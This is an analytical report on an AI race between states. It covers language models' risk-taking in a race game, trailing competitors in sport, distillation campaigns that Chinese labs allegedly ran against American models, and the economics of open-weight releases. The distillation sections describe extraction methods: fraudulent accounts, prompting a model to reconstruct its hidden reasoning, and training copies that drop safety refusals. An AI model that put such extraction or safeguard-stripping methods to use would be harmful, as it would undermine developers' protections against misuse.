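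Changing that description from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A simulation in which AI models play a trailing state could therefore mostly reproduce the character its designers wrote into the instructions.

How well the models understood the race is also uncertain. Pham and colleagues tested this on a separate, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time and expected payoffs 17 percent of the time. Its rate of Unsafe play ranged from 0 to about 33 percent when the same rules were presented through different stories. The seven main models may do better, but a model can make a sensible-looking choice without having followed the race.

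### Athletes and laboratory subjects who trail

In a simpler laboratory contest, two people each chose once between a safe and a risky strategy. In *Risk-taking tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka (2010) predicted that these choices would depend on the size of any lead and on whether the two risky strategies tended to succeed or fail together. The subjects mostly behaved as predicted.

An example shows why both conditions matter. Suppose the safe strategy adds 2 points, the risky one adds 4 or 0 with equal chance, and the leader is 1 point ahead. If the leader plays safe, a laggard who gambles wins half the time. If the leader gambles too, the laggard wins a quarter of the time when the results are independent, and never if the two gambles always succeed or fail together. If the lead were 3 points, the laggard would lose to a safe leader even if its gamble succeeded.

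The stakes are larger in professional sport. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) examines 3,763 weightlifters at Olympic Games and at World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. Lifters have three attempts at each of two lifts, and only the best successful attempt at each counts. Before each attempt, they announce the weight they will try. A heavier weight is worth more but harder to lift, so the announcement shows how much risk a lifter intended to take, whether or not the attempt succeeded.

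Lifters took more risk by announcing heavier weights as their rank dropped from first to sixth. At lower ranks the announced weight declined, and below seventeenth place it was about the same as in first. In sixth place, lifters announced at least 1.8 kg more than in first, about half the usual increase between attempts. Simpler estimates, which account less well for how earlier attempts affect rank, give a difference of 0.7 to 0.9 kg. Genakos and Pagliero compared the same athlete at different moments in a single competition, so the result does not simply reflect bolder athletes ranking lower.

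The value of each place also seems to affect risk-taking. In one set of estimates, the largest increases in risk between neighbouring places were 0.40 kg from first to second and 0.24 kg from third to fourth, where an athlete drops out of the medals. A bronze medallist has something to protect, as does a trailing state with a high runner-up value. The fall in risk-taking further down the rankings fits the idea from the worked comparison that the most reckless laggard may be one that is still fairly close to the leader.

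Being in the lead seems to hurt performance. Genakos and Pagliero found that an athlete was at least 10 percent more likely to lift a given weight when ranked sixth than when ranked first, which they attribute to the pressure of leading. If people running a leading AI project react similarly, they may make more mistakes as they try to keep their lead.

Evidence from football is mixed. Grund and Gürtler, cited by Genakos and Pagliero, found that losing teams were more likely to make risky substitutions. But *Leading-effect vs. Risk-taking in Dynamic Tournaments* (Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach, 2013) found very little additional risk-taking by trailing teams in contests decided over two matches. The order of home and away matches was random, so differences in ability could not easily explain the result.

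### Who sabotages whom

The rise in unfair play by weaker judo fighters after the 2009 rule change is consistent with the idea that a trailing state would attack the leader. A leader can also have a reason to sabotage a rival, because doing so protects its lead.

In *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments*, Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach (2017) looked for sabotage by leaders and risk-taking by laggards in the same contests between professional teams, and found evidence for neither. The result counts against a general rule that leaders sabotage and laggards gamble, at least among professionals with clear incentives. It is little help in judging whether a competitor would give up one tactic for the other, because neither appeared clearly enough to compare.

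Testing that requires making one tactic easier and seeing whether competitors use the other more or less. Judo's rule change made sabotage easier. If weaker fighters also tried fewer risky throws after the change, sabotage was replacing risk-taking, but if they tried more, the two tactics increased together. A rise in sabotage alone can't show which happened.

Whether sabotage replaces risk-taking in AI could also depend on when sabotage is available. A football team can foul an opponent and make a risky substitution in the same match. A state that attacked a rival's data centres might then need to hurry its own project before the rival recovered, so sabotage could make it more willing to take risks, even if sabotage replaced risk-taking in sport.

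### From players to states

The AI race game gave trailing players only one way to speed up, so their choices don't show whether they would have preferred to copy, steal or sabotage. Researchers could add these options. For example, a trailing player could give up a few points to move to within half a step of the leader, or risk a penalty to push the leader back a step.

Second place was also worth very little in the game. In a nine-round race with a prize of 100 points, two players who always chose Unsafe would each earn 18 points from the rounds, and most losers would earn less than that. A low value for second place favoured recklessness in the worked comparison, yet even here the effect of falling behind was small and uncertain. An experiment could give some groups a larger second prize to test whether this makes trailing players more careful.

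In the game, a setback took only the winner's earnings, so a player who always chose Safe was completely protected. A state that develops AI carefully could still suffer from a rival's accident, which gives it less reason to hold back than the player had. But a reckless state could harm many others, and a government that cared about them would have a reason for restraint that the game left out.

Players could earn at most £5 on top of a fixed £2 fee. People might be more careful if they stood to lose their country's security, or more willing to gamble if they stood to lose power. Weightlifters have careers at stake, but a failed lift uses up one attempt and leaves their earlier successes in place. None of these studies includes an outcome much worse than losing, though the prospect of one could deter a trailing state from reckless AI development.

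Players also decided alone, within two minutes. A government has advisers, intelligence agencies and usually more time, although it may have to satisfy generals, companies or voters who want it to hurry. The experiments are better evidence of how an individual leader might react than of what a government would finally decide.

The players' reaction to a rival's last move may be the most relevant to states. If governments respond as the players did, a leader that visibly cut its safety tests could make a trailing state more reckless even if the gap stayed the same. But players saw every Unsafe move their rival made, while states see little of each other's safety testing, so a trailing state may react to what it suspects the leader is doing.

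## Distillation campaigns and how far they close the gap

Players in the AI race game could speed up only by cutting safety, but Chinese AI companies can also catch up by training their models on the outputs of American ones. American companies and three US government agencies accuse six Chinese companies of doing this on a huge scale. The evidence that the copying happens is fairly strong, but the evidence on how much it helps is much weaker.

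### Learning from a model's answers

Helen Toner (2026), who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told a US Senate committee that distillation began as a way to make small models out of large ones. In the original method, which Google researchers published in 2015, the small model learned to match the probability the large model gave to every possible label, not just the label it chose. For a photograph it labels as a bus, the large model might give 20 percent to lorry and almost nothing to banana. Companies that sell access to closed models usually return only text, so a rival has to work from written answers.

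The rival's engineers first choose the skills they want, such as fixing software, and write large numbers of tasks that require them. A typical prompt in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) asks for expert data analysis with complete reasoning. A distiller sends tens of thousands of variations of this prompt, which an ordinary customer might send once.

The engineers then collect the answers and, where they can, the reasoning. Current models work through hard problems in written steps, which are valuable for training because they show how to reach the answer. Many American developers hide these steps. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company DeepSeek of asking Claude, Anthropic's model, to explain finished answers step by step. This produces a plausible reconstruction of the reasoning, which may differ from the original.

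The engineers discard duplicates, errors and weak answers, then train their own model to imitate the rest, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a small example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen.

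The copier then uses reinforcement learning, in which its model attempts difficult problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. A program can check the answer to a sum, but judging whether a model has correctly rewritten a large piece of software takes another capable model. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, describes copiers using American models as judges for such tasks. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude this way.

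*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that copied data mostly gives a model a starting point and that the big gains come from reinforcement learning. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* takes a similar view. The starting point still matters, because a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. If a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 10,000 attempts, a thousand attempts would probably produce no successes. If training on copied solutions raised the rate to 1 in 20, a thousand attempts would produce about 50. But the copier would still need its own chips, engineers and problems to turn those 50 successes into a much better model.

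### Which skills transfer

Distillation should work best for skills that a copier can break into many separate tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic says all three campaigns it described in February targeted coding, the use of software tools and the reasoning that models need to act on their own.

CNAS finds that Chinese models come closer to American ones on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, than on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. This could be because technical skills are easier to copy, or because Chinese companies have put their limited resources into commercially useful skills. CNAS concedes that outsiders can't tell these explanations apart.

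How much a company gains from distillation also depends on what it can already do. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, calls the benefits "very jagged". He expects large gains where a company has not yet built its own training process for a skill. A company that already has a good process would presumably learn less.

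A copier doesn't obtain the model's weights, the methods behind it or the knowledge needed to build its successor. Toner told the Senate that distillation cannot steal a whole model but can let a developer speed up or skip some stages of training. A White House memo of April 2026 said that copied models can look comparable on selected benchmarks without matching the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer always true, citing the cyber skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1. The copier's own reinforcement learning could explain such a result, since it can take a model beyond the examples it started from.

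### The reported campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies gained access through commercial resellers. In June, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Anthropic told US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks.

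| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Skills targeted | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding politically sensitive topics | 1.4–3.8 billion |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | 32–85 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding, tool use | 120–325 billion |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Independent action, software engineering, long tasks | 270–720 billion |

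Tokens are the short pieces of text that models process. The last column extends Lambert's estimate, quoted by CNAS, that the first 16 million exchanges totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens. The extension assumes that exchanges were about equally long for every company.

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, details that matched the public profiles of their staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved almost half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which suggests that MiniMax valued it much more than the one it had been using.

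OpenAI made similar accusations in a letter to the House Select Committee on China. It said DeepSeek employees wrote programs to collect the outputs of American models and found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to passages quoted in Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning but did not say who was responsible.

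The US government made its own accusation on 8 September 2026, in the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The three agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and say it took place "likely with Chinese government awareness".

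Saying that the Chinese government knows about the distillation campaigns is a weaker charge than saying that it directs them. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents and found that the government encourages distillation as a way to bring cheap AI into factories, but the government documents do not tell companies to copy American models. The campaigns could therefore be a national strategy, or the work of competing companies whose government has little reason to stop them.

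Some details of the advisory also don't fit easily with release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after DeepSeek released R1. The agencies may mean later versions of the Chinese models. They also say Moonshot used significant data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) points out that Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, only 37 days after Fable 5 came out. Moonshot could have added copied examples during the last weeks of fine-tuning, but a model of K3's size would have finished most of its training before then. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3.

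### Denials and interests

China's government rejects the accusations. The Commerce Ministry calls them baseless and describes distillation as a neutral technique that companies use worldwide, in a statement translated in full in National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation*. It accuses Washington of using security agencies to protect private companies and threatens countermeasures if the US uses the issue to suppress Chinese companies. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance, and that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to AP's questions. Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), published in the state-run Global Times, objects that the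 agencies provided no evidence.

Chinese officials seem to have been less dismissive in private. Reuters reports that at talks in Chengdu in July they defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft. They made no concrete commitments.

The Commerce Ministry also accuses American companies of extensively distilling Chinese models. At least one American company, Thinking Machines, used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early fine-tuning of its model Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. But Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights, so Thinking Machines did not need false accounts to use it. While the American complaint is mainly about deception, the Chinese complaint is partly about exclusion, because the ministry also calls the regional restrictions in American companies' user agreements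 unfair.

The accusers have interests of their own. Anthropic favours limits on chip exports to China and argues that distillation strengthens the case for them, because the Chinese progress that seems to show the limits have failed actually depends on American models. Osmonbekov (2026), in Fortune, links the dispute with Alibaba to whether Anthropic could defend its lead if it sold shares to the public. An accusation of copying may win government protection, but it also gives investors reason to think that rivals can reproduce the product cheaply. A commentary from Fudan University argues that the White House wants to keep access to advanced AI, and competition over it, aligned with American interests.

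The accusations could still be true. Three competing American companies have described similar conduct, and Anthropic's account is detailed. But the numbers come only from the accusers. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, warns that nobody has independently verified them, even though SCSP is itself alarmed by the copying.

### From exchanges to capability

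A large number of exchanges does not prove a large gain in capability. CNAS tries to connect the two by comparing the tokens copied in Anthropic's first three cases with the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for R1's supervised fine-tuning. CNAS says even a third of the copied total would be orders of magnitude larger. On Lambert's figures, a third would be 8 to 21 times larger, which is closer to one order of magnitude.

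The campaigns also differed greatly in size. DeepSeek's share comes to less than 4 billion tokens, fewer than R1's fine-tuning data contained. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, points out that DeepSeek made by far the fewest exchanges of the three companies yet builds some of China's strongest models. If copying were the main source of China's progress, we would expect the company that copied most to have the strongest models.

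That comparison has weaknesses too. Anthropic can count only the exchanges it detected on its own service, and DeepSeek may have relied more on OpenAI. A small number of examples can also have a large effect. Asia Financial's *Curbing Chinese Access to US AI Models May be Hard* notes that DeepSeek showed that fewer than a million samples from a strong model could drastically improve a smaller one. But the smaller models in that result were much weaker than their teacher, and the result may not apply to a model already close to the frontier. Lambert thinks DeepSeek probably used the small volume of Claude data it collected for reinforcement learning to start off an internal model or run a minor experiment.

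CNAS also argues that the companies compete in a ruthless market and have gone to great trouble to copy American models, so it would be a remarkable mistake if copying brought no benefit. This is convincing, but it implies only that copying is worth more than it costs. Copying is cheap, so even a modest benefit would justify it. Beren, whose company Zyphra distils other models, says the main attraction is that buying answers from a model costs far less than hiring human experts to write them.

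The best test would be to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data, and compare the results. CNAS explains that outsiders cannot do this because they lack the original model, its private training data and the copied answers, and because each training run could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

The history of the gap does not settle whether copying drives the catch-up either. By SCSP's approximate readings from a chart of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. Most of the narrowing came before, or soon after, the earliest copying in the agencies' account, and the gap widened during 2025 while several of the alleged campaigns were under way. This timing counts against the claim, but Chinese companies could have copied earlier without being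 caught, and without copying they might have fallen further behind in 2025. SCSP also cautions that the narrowing does not show what caused it.

Informed opinion is similarly divided. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Kyle Chan, in testimony to Congress, described Chinese advances in making models cheaper to run, including ways to store their numbers less precisely with little loss of quality. Just Security, which favours sanctions, accepts that outsiders can hardly measure the gain from distillation. Toner judged that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up. Her view seems the most reasonable reading of the public evidence. Copying probably saves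 these companies time and money on particular skills, but their own work accounts for much of their progress.

The benefit also differs between companies. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent laboratories copy because they lack good data, while those inside large technology groups can get data from their parent company's users. The article came out before Anthropic's charge against Alibaba was public. If the charge is correct, the largest known campaign came from a large technology group, which by the article's reasoning should have had the least need to copy.

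Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* concludes that reproducing rivals' work and training on their outputs mainly help a laboratory catch up with them rather than overtake them. This fits the worked comparison, where copying did little to raise a state's chance of winning but made second place more valuable. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said more bluntly that companies that distil American models can never get ahead.

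A company that copies a leader's models might eventually overtake it if AI begins to do much of the research on new models. CNAS worries that a company could copy enough research skill from a leading model to speed up its own development and then need that model less. MiniMax already claims that its M2.7 model helped to train itself. Even then, a company with much less computing power would find it hard to overtake a leader running similar AI researchers on many more chips.

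### Whether distillation is theft

American officials and companies often call distillation theft. Sokhansanj argues that the word is wrong, because a distiller only sends the model questions and collects its answers, without entering the developer's internal systems or taking the weights.

He argues that copyright, patents and trade secret law are each poorly suited to stopping distillation. Copyright could protect a model's code, but a distiller does not copy it, and American law does not treat an AI system as the author of what it writes. Patents don't fit either, because learning from a model's answers does not in itself reproduce a patented method. Trade secret law requires a company to make reasonable efforts to keep information secret, but an AI company sells its model's ordinary answers to anyone with an account.

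The trade secret argument is strongest for hidden reasoning. Sokhansanj accepts that the case would be different if distillers could obtain a model's full private reasoning, but he sees no evidence that they do. CNAS and Lambert believe that copiers do get models to reveal reasoning that developers meant to hide. If they are right, part of Sokhansanj's argument is weaker, though a court would still have to decide whether text that a model gives to a user counts as secret. Just Security, which otherwise uses the language of theft, concedes that the legal question is new.

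Distillation often breaks a company's terms of service, as does much ordinary misuse. Since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, breaking such terms has generally not been enough for liability under the main American anti-hacking law. Using false identities to return after a company has cut off access is more serious and might be a crime. Sokhansanj therefore sees the fraudulent access as the illegal part, rather than learning from the model's outputs.

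The distinction also affects how risky the strategy is for a trailing state. A government can defend distillation as normal commercial practice, as China does, and the leader has no clear act of sabotage or burglary to answer. That should make retaliation milder than for an attack on a data centre, but does not rule it out. Bessent wrote in July that sanctions would be an option when covert distillation amounted to theft, so the legal argument is partly about how the leader may respond.

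### What a copier cannot learn

A copier needs continued access to the leader's models. Each new American model makes some copied skills out of date, as MiniMax's switch to a newer version of Claude suggests. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. But one company's access may be enough for several. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American skill and published its model, the others can learn from that model without access to an American one.

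A copier also cannot distil a model that the leader has not deployed. In January 2025, OpenAI told Reuters that its protections included a careful process for deciding which advanced capabilities to put in released models. A leader can still limit who may use a model after releasing it. Restrictions on Fable 5 began on 12 June 2026, three days after its release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

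Each month the leader waits before releasing a model adds a month to the copier's lag behind the leader's best internal system. If a copier needs four months to match a released model, lengthening the leader's wait from three months to nine raises that lag from seven months to 13.

If a model were withheld, the trailing state could still try to steal it. In the earlier example from Commey's model, losing distillation would lengthen the state's expected wait from about 1.2 years to three.

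Copying can also transfer a skill without the safeguards. The copier chooses the tasks, so it can collect thousands of programming solutions without a single example of the model refusing a dangerous request. Fine-tuning on those solutions improves a model's programming without training it to refuse such requests. Anthropic therefore thinks copied models are unlikely to keep its protections against uses such as developing biological weapons. According to ASIS International, the White House memo also warned that copiers can remove protections on purpose.

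A copier can also add restrictions. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to write answers that avoided politically sensitive subjects, probably to train its own models to do the same. Chinese developers could likewise train their models to refuse dangerous requests, if they chose to spend the money. Sokhansanj wants the US government to test whether distillation transfers dangerous skills or removes safeguards before imposing stronger measures.

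Copying instead of racing recklessly still carries risks, because a company that copies may acquire dangerous capabilities before it has learned to control them. Publishing the model's weights spreads the danger further. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* reports that Chinese military and public security bodies are using models built partly by distillation.

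### What it costs to stop the copying

Anthropic has built programs that look for distillation in its traffic, tightened checks on the types of account that copiers most often exploit, and begun sharing warning signs with other companies. It is also working on ways to make its models' answers less useful for training other models. The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend similar steps, including subtly changing the answers that suspected copiers receive.

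Toner told the Senate that many of these defences would wrongly flag legitimate use and create barriers to normal business. Altered answers are a particular problem because a customer wrongly suspected of copying might rely on worse answers without knowing it. A determined copier, by contrast, has good reason to check the quality of the answers it collects, and the agencies report that some Chinese companies already do.

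Companies also struggle to combine what they know. A campaign may spread its requests over several services, so each company sees only a small part of it. According to CNAS, Amazon's cloud business promises customers not to share their prompts or a model's answers with the model's developer. That promise protects ordinary businesses, but it can also hide distillation from the developer. American competition and privacy laws make companies cautious about exchanging information on users, and CNAS wants the government to clarify what they may share.

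Sanctions would shift some of the burden to the copier. Export controls alone would not, because the US government does not currently treat a model's answers as a controlled export. Just Security proposes first imposing trade restrictions on the Chinese companies, then limiting their use of American cloud computing, and finally cutting them off from the American financial system. It acknowledges that China could respond by restricting exports of critical minerals, for which the United States has few substitutes. The sanctions would also affect businesses elsewhere that use Chinese models.

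Chip restrictions limit distillation less directly. The leader's servers generate the answers, but the copier still needs its own chips to train on those answers and to carry out reinforcement learning. The US government announced further restrictions on 16 November 2026. But such restrictions also make independent development more expensive, which increases the value of whatever a Chinese company can copy.

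Withholding models is the most reliable protection against distillation, and probably the most expensive. The leader gives up sales that help pay for its next model, and customers may turn to a competitor. Secrecy also makes it harder for anyone outside the company, including a rival government, to judge what its AI can do. Toner argues that companies should not use protecting intellectual property as an excuse to hide information about risks. She proposes that they disclose test results and how far AI is automating their own research, neither of which would do much to help a competitor build a model.

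Even with perfect protection against distillation, Chinese companies could still get some of its benefits. Beren thinks China has enough experts who could write training material as good as what American companies buy. A company that lost access to Claude could hire them, though they would be slower and more expensive.

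## Open-weight releases and what they take from the leader

A trailing company that has built a strong model, perhaps partly by distillation, can sell access to it or publish the weights. Most leading Chinese companies have chosen to publish. Yoon argued in *Why China is suddenly flooding the market with powerful AI models* (March 2025) that this could prevent American companies from selling AI as an exclusive product, since few customers would pay for a closed model if a free one were as good.

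The erosion argument is that a free model close to the frontier forces the leader to lower its prices, which reduces the revenue it can spend on research and so shrinks its lead. Meanwhile, the laggard would gain customers and influence as companies and governments elsewhere build on its models. There is good evidence that prices have fallen and that many people use Chinese open models, but little sign so far that the leader's revenue or research has suffered.

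### Lower prices

A company that publishes a model's weights can't charge much more for using it than it costs to run, because anyone who owns or rents enough AI chips can offer the same model and compete on price. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), Marco Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compares two Chinese models with their American competitors. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview.

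Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, was much less of a bargain. It cost $15 per million tokens, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it produced about 130 million tokens on a standard set of tests, compared with 63 million for a typical model. Running all the tests cost $2,437 with K3, $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 with Anthropic's Fable 5. K3 was also less than half as fast as either. Most people can't run it themselves, because its 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each.

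Prices have fallen across the industry. *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News, cites a Morningstar estimate that the cost of processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in November 2026. OpenAI cut the price of a flagship model by 80 percent in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20 percent in September. Chinese open models probably contributed to the decline. But American companies also compete with each other, and better chips and methods make every model cheaper to run, so the fall in prices does not measure the effect of open release.

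### Revenue that kept growing

Lower prices reduce revenue only if customers don't buy enough extra to make up for them. If the price halves and usage triples, revenue rises by half. Taboga estimates usage from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many different models:

| Week beginning | All models, trillion tokens | Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, trillion tokens | Share of the four companies |
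|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four American companies lost most of their share in the first half of 2026, but use of their closed models was still almost 40 times what it had been when R1 came out. OpenRouter makes switching between models easy, so it probably attracts customers who care about price. Its figures also exclude customers who buy directly from a developer.

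Open models have taken a larger share of usage than of spending. AFP reports that on Vercel, another platform that routes requests between models, open models processed more than half of the text in August 2026, up from 13 percent in April. Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of customers' spending on the platform.

The most reliable revenue figures come from Anthropic, which had to disclose them to sell shares to the public. According to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), its revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Growth slowed in the third quarter, when K3 came out. Revenue rose 47 percent that quarter, from $11.56 billion to $16.96 billion according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), after rising about 145 percent in the second. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* suggests other reasons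 for the slowdown, including a strong new model from OpenAI, customers' dislike of several Claude models and a possible seasonal dip.

Growth on this scale is hard to reconcile with the claim that open models have already crippled Anthropic, though the company might have grown even faster without them. Taboga mentions a start-up, Lindy, that reportedly saved several million dollars by moving all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek. Anthropic warns investors that customers may switch to cheaper or open-source models, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026).

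Even a fall in sales would not immediately force Anthropic to cut its research. At the end of June it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, most of it raised from investors. But it has also committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, so it depends on investors continuing to believe in its future sales. An open release could therefore hurt the leader by changing investors' expectations well before its revenue fell.

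### How investors reacted to R1 and K3

Taboga compared share prices around the two releases. For R1 he measured the change between the close of trading on 24 January 2025 and the close on 27 January, because the market reacted several days after the release. For K3 he used 15 to 17 July 2026. Among the results were:

| | R1 | K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large American companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
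| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology companies) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (owner of Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Anthropic (futures) | – | −1.8% |
| OpenAI (futures) | – | −5.0% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | – | −35.1% |

These are raw price changes, and Taboga does not claim that the releases caused them. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods. In July, investors were also reassessing chip companies in general, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Other news could have made the releases' effect look smaller just as easily as larger.

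The two episodes differed most in which companies lost value. DeepSeek claimed to have trained R1 very cheaply, and investors seem to have concluded that the industry would need fewer chips, so Nvidia fell furthest. That conclusion was wrong, or at least premature, since Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion between the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026. K3 came with no claim of cheap training. Its release added one more supplier at roughly the existing price, and two other Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, lost the most.

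Futures linked to Anthropic's value fell less than the Nasdaq 100, while those linked to OpenAI's fell somewhat more. Both trade on cryptocurrency exchanges, where a few buyers can move the price, so they are weak evidence. Still, investors would probably have sold more heavily if they had expected free models to ruin the American labs.

Taboga's explanation is that customers buy a service that includes not only the weights but also the software that manages the model, its connections to other tools and up-to-date information, enough chips to answer quickly, and a supplier they can hold responsible if something goes wrong. Publishing the weights doesn't provide the rest of that service. Moonshot itself had to stop accepting new subscribers within days of announcing K3 because it could not serve them all.

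He compares this with the spread of free software in the 1990s. Free programs for running websites helped the internet grow, which created demand for databases and other products that companies still sold. Microsoft, once hostile to the free operating system Linux, ended up selling support for it. On this view, an open release moves profits from the part of the industry that becomes free to other parts. Companies that own valuable assets in those other parts can gain, but companies that depend on selling what is now free can lose heavily. Anthropic, which gets nearly all its revenue from its AI products, is more exposed than Google, which also sells advertising and cloud computing.

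The K3 episode should worry a government that wants to use open release against a rival. If Taboga's reading is right, the first companies to suffer were the developer's domestic competitors that offered similar models and had no other business to rely on. A two-day fall in share prices does not show lasting damage, but it could make it harder for Z.ai and MiniMax to raise money for their next models.

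### Who builds on Chinese models

Several foreign developers have built their models on Chinese ones. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, Rakuten built Rakuten AI 3.0 on DeepSeek V3. The model was Japan's largest when it appeared in March 2026, and the Japanese government had paid part of the cost. Outsiders discovered the model's origin from its configuration files. Singapore's main national model, Sea-Lion, is based on Alibaba's Qwen. Jordamøn (2026), in *The open-source runway*, counts 113,000 variants of Qwen made by outside developers.

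It is less clear how much the trailing state gains from this. Rakuten has its own copy of DeepSeek V3, pays nothing to use it and would keep it if relations between Japan and China broke down. China's influence depends more on future models. For a company that has built its products around Qwen, the next version of Qwen will be the easiest upgrade, and the Chinese government could threaten to withhold it. But the company could keep using the old version while it looked for a replacement. OpenAI, Google and Nvidia also publish open models, so the threat would be serious only if these were much worse than the Chinese ones.

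Some governments limit their dependence on Chinese suppliers. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech Republic adopted a similar restriction that July. Such bans work best against services that send data to China. A company that runs the published weights on its own machines avoids sending data there, although the model could still have flaws or biases from its training.

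### What the laggard gives up

The leader can download an open model too. American companies used to give a rival this kind of help. The Decoder's *China's AI models soar with help from US open-source technology* (2024) describes how Chinese companies built on American open models to catch up. The Diplomat's *Is China Waking up to the Dangers of AI?* (2024) adds that the Chinese military had reportedly used Meta's Llama. That broke Meta's terms of use, but Meta had no way to enforce them.

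The strongest open models are now Chinese, so American companies can study them, adopt their methods and build products on them. A new technique may free up more computing power for the leader than for the country that invented it. If a Chinese company published a way to halve the computing power needed to run models, and the United States had 16 times as much computing power as China, American companies could free up 16 times as much as Chinese companies could. The leader may gain less if it already has a better method.

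An open release also costs the developer sales. Moonshot had annual recurring revenue of about $300 million in June 2026, while Anthropic took in $11.56 billion in that quarter. Open release explains only part of this difference, since Anthropic also has better models, more chips and richer customers. Moonshot has had trouble serving its subscribers, and a company without enough chips to serve its customers loses little when they run the model elsewhere. Publishing weights may therefore cost a Chinese company less than it would cost an American one.

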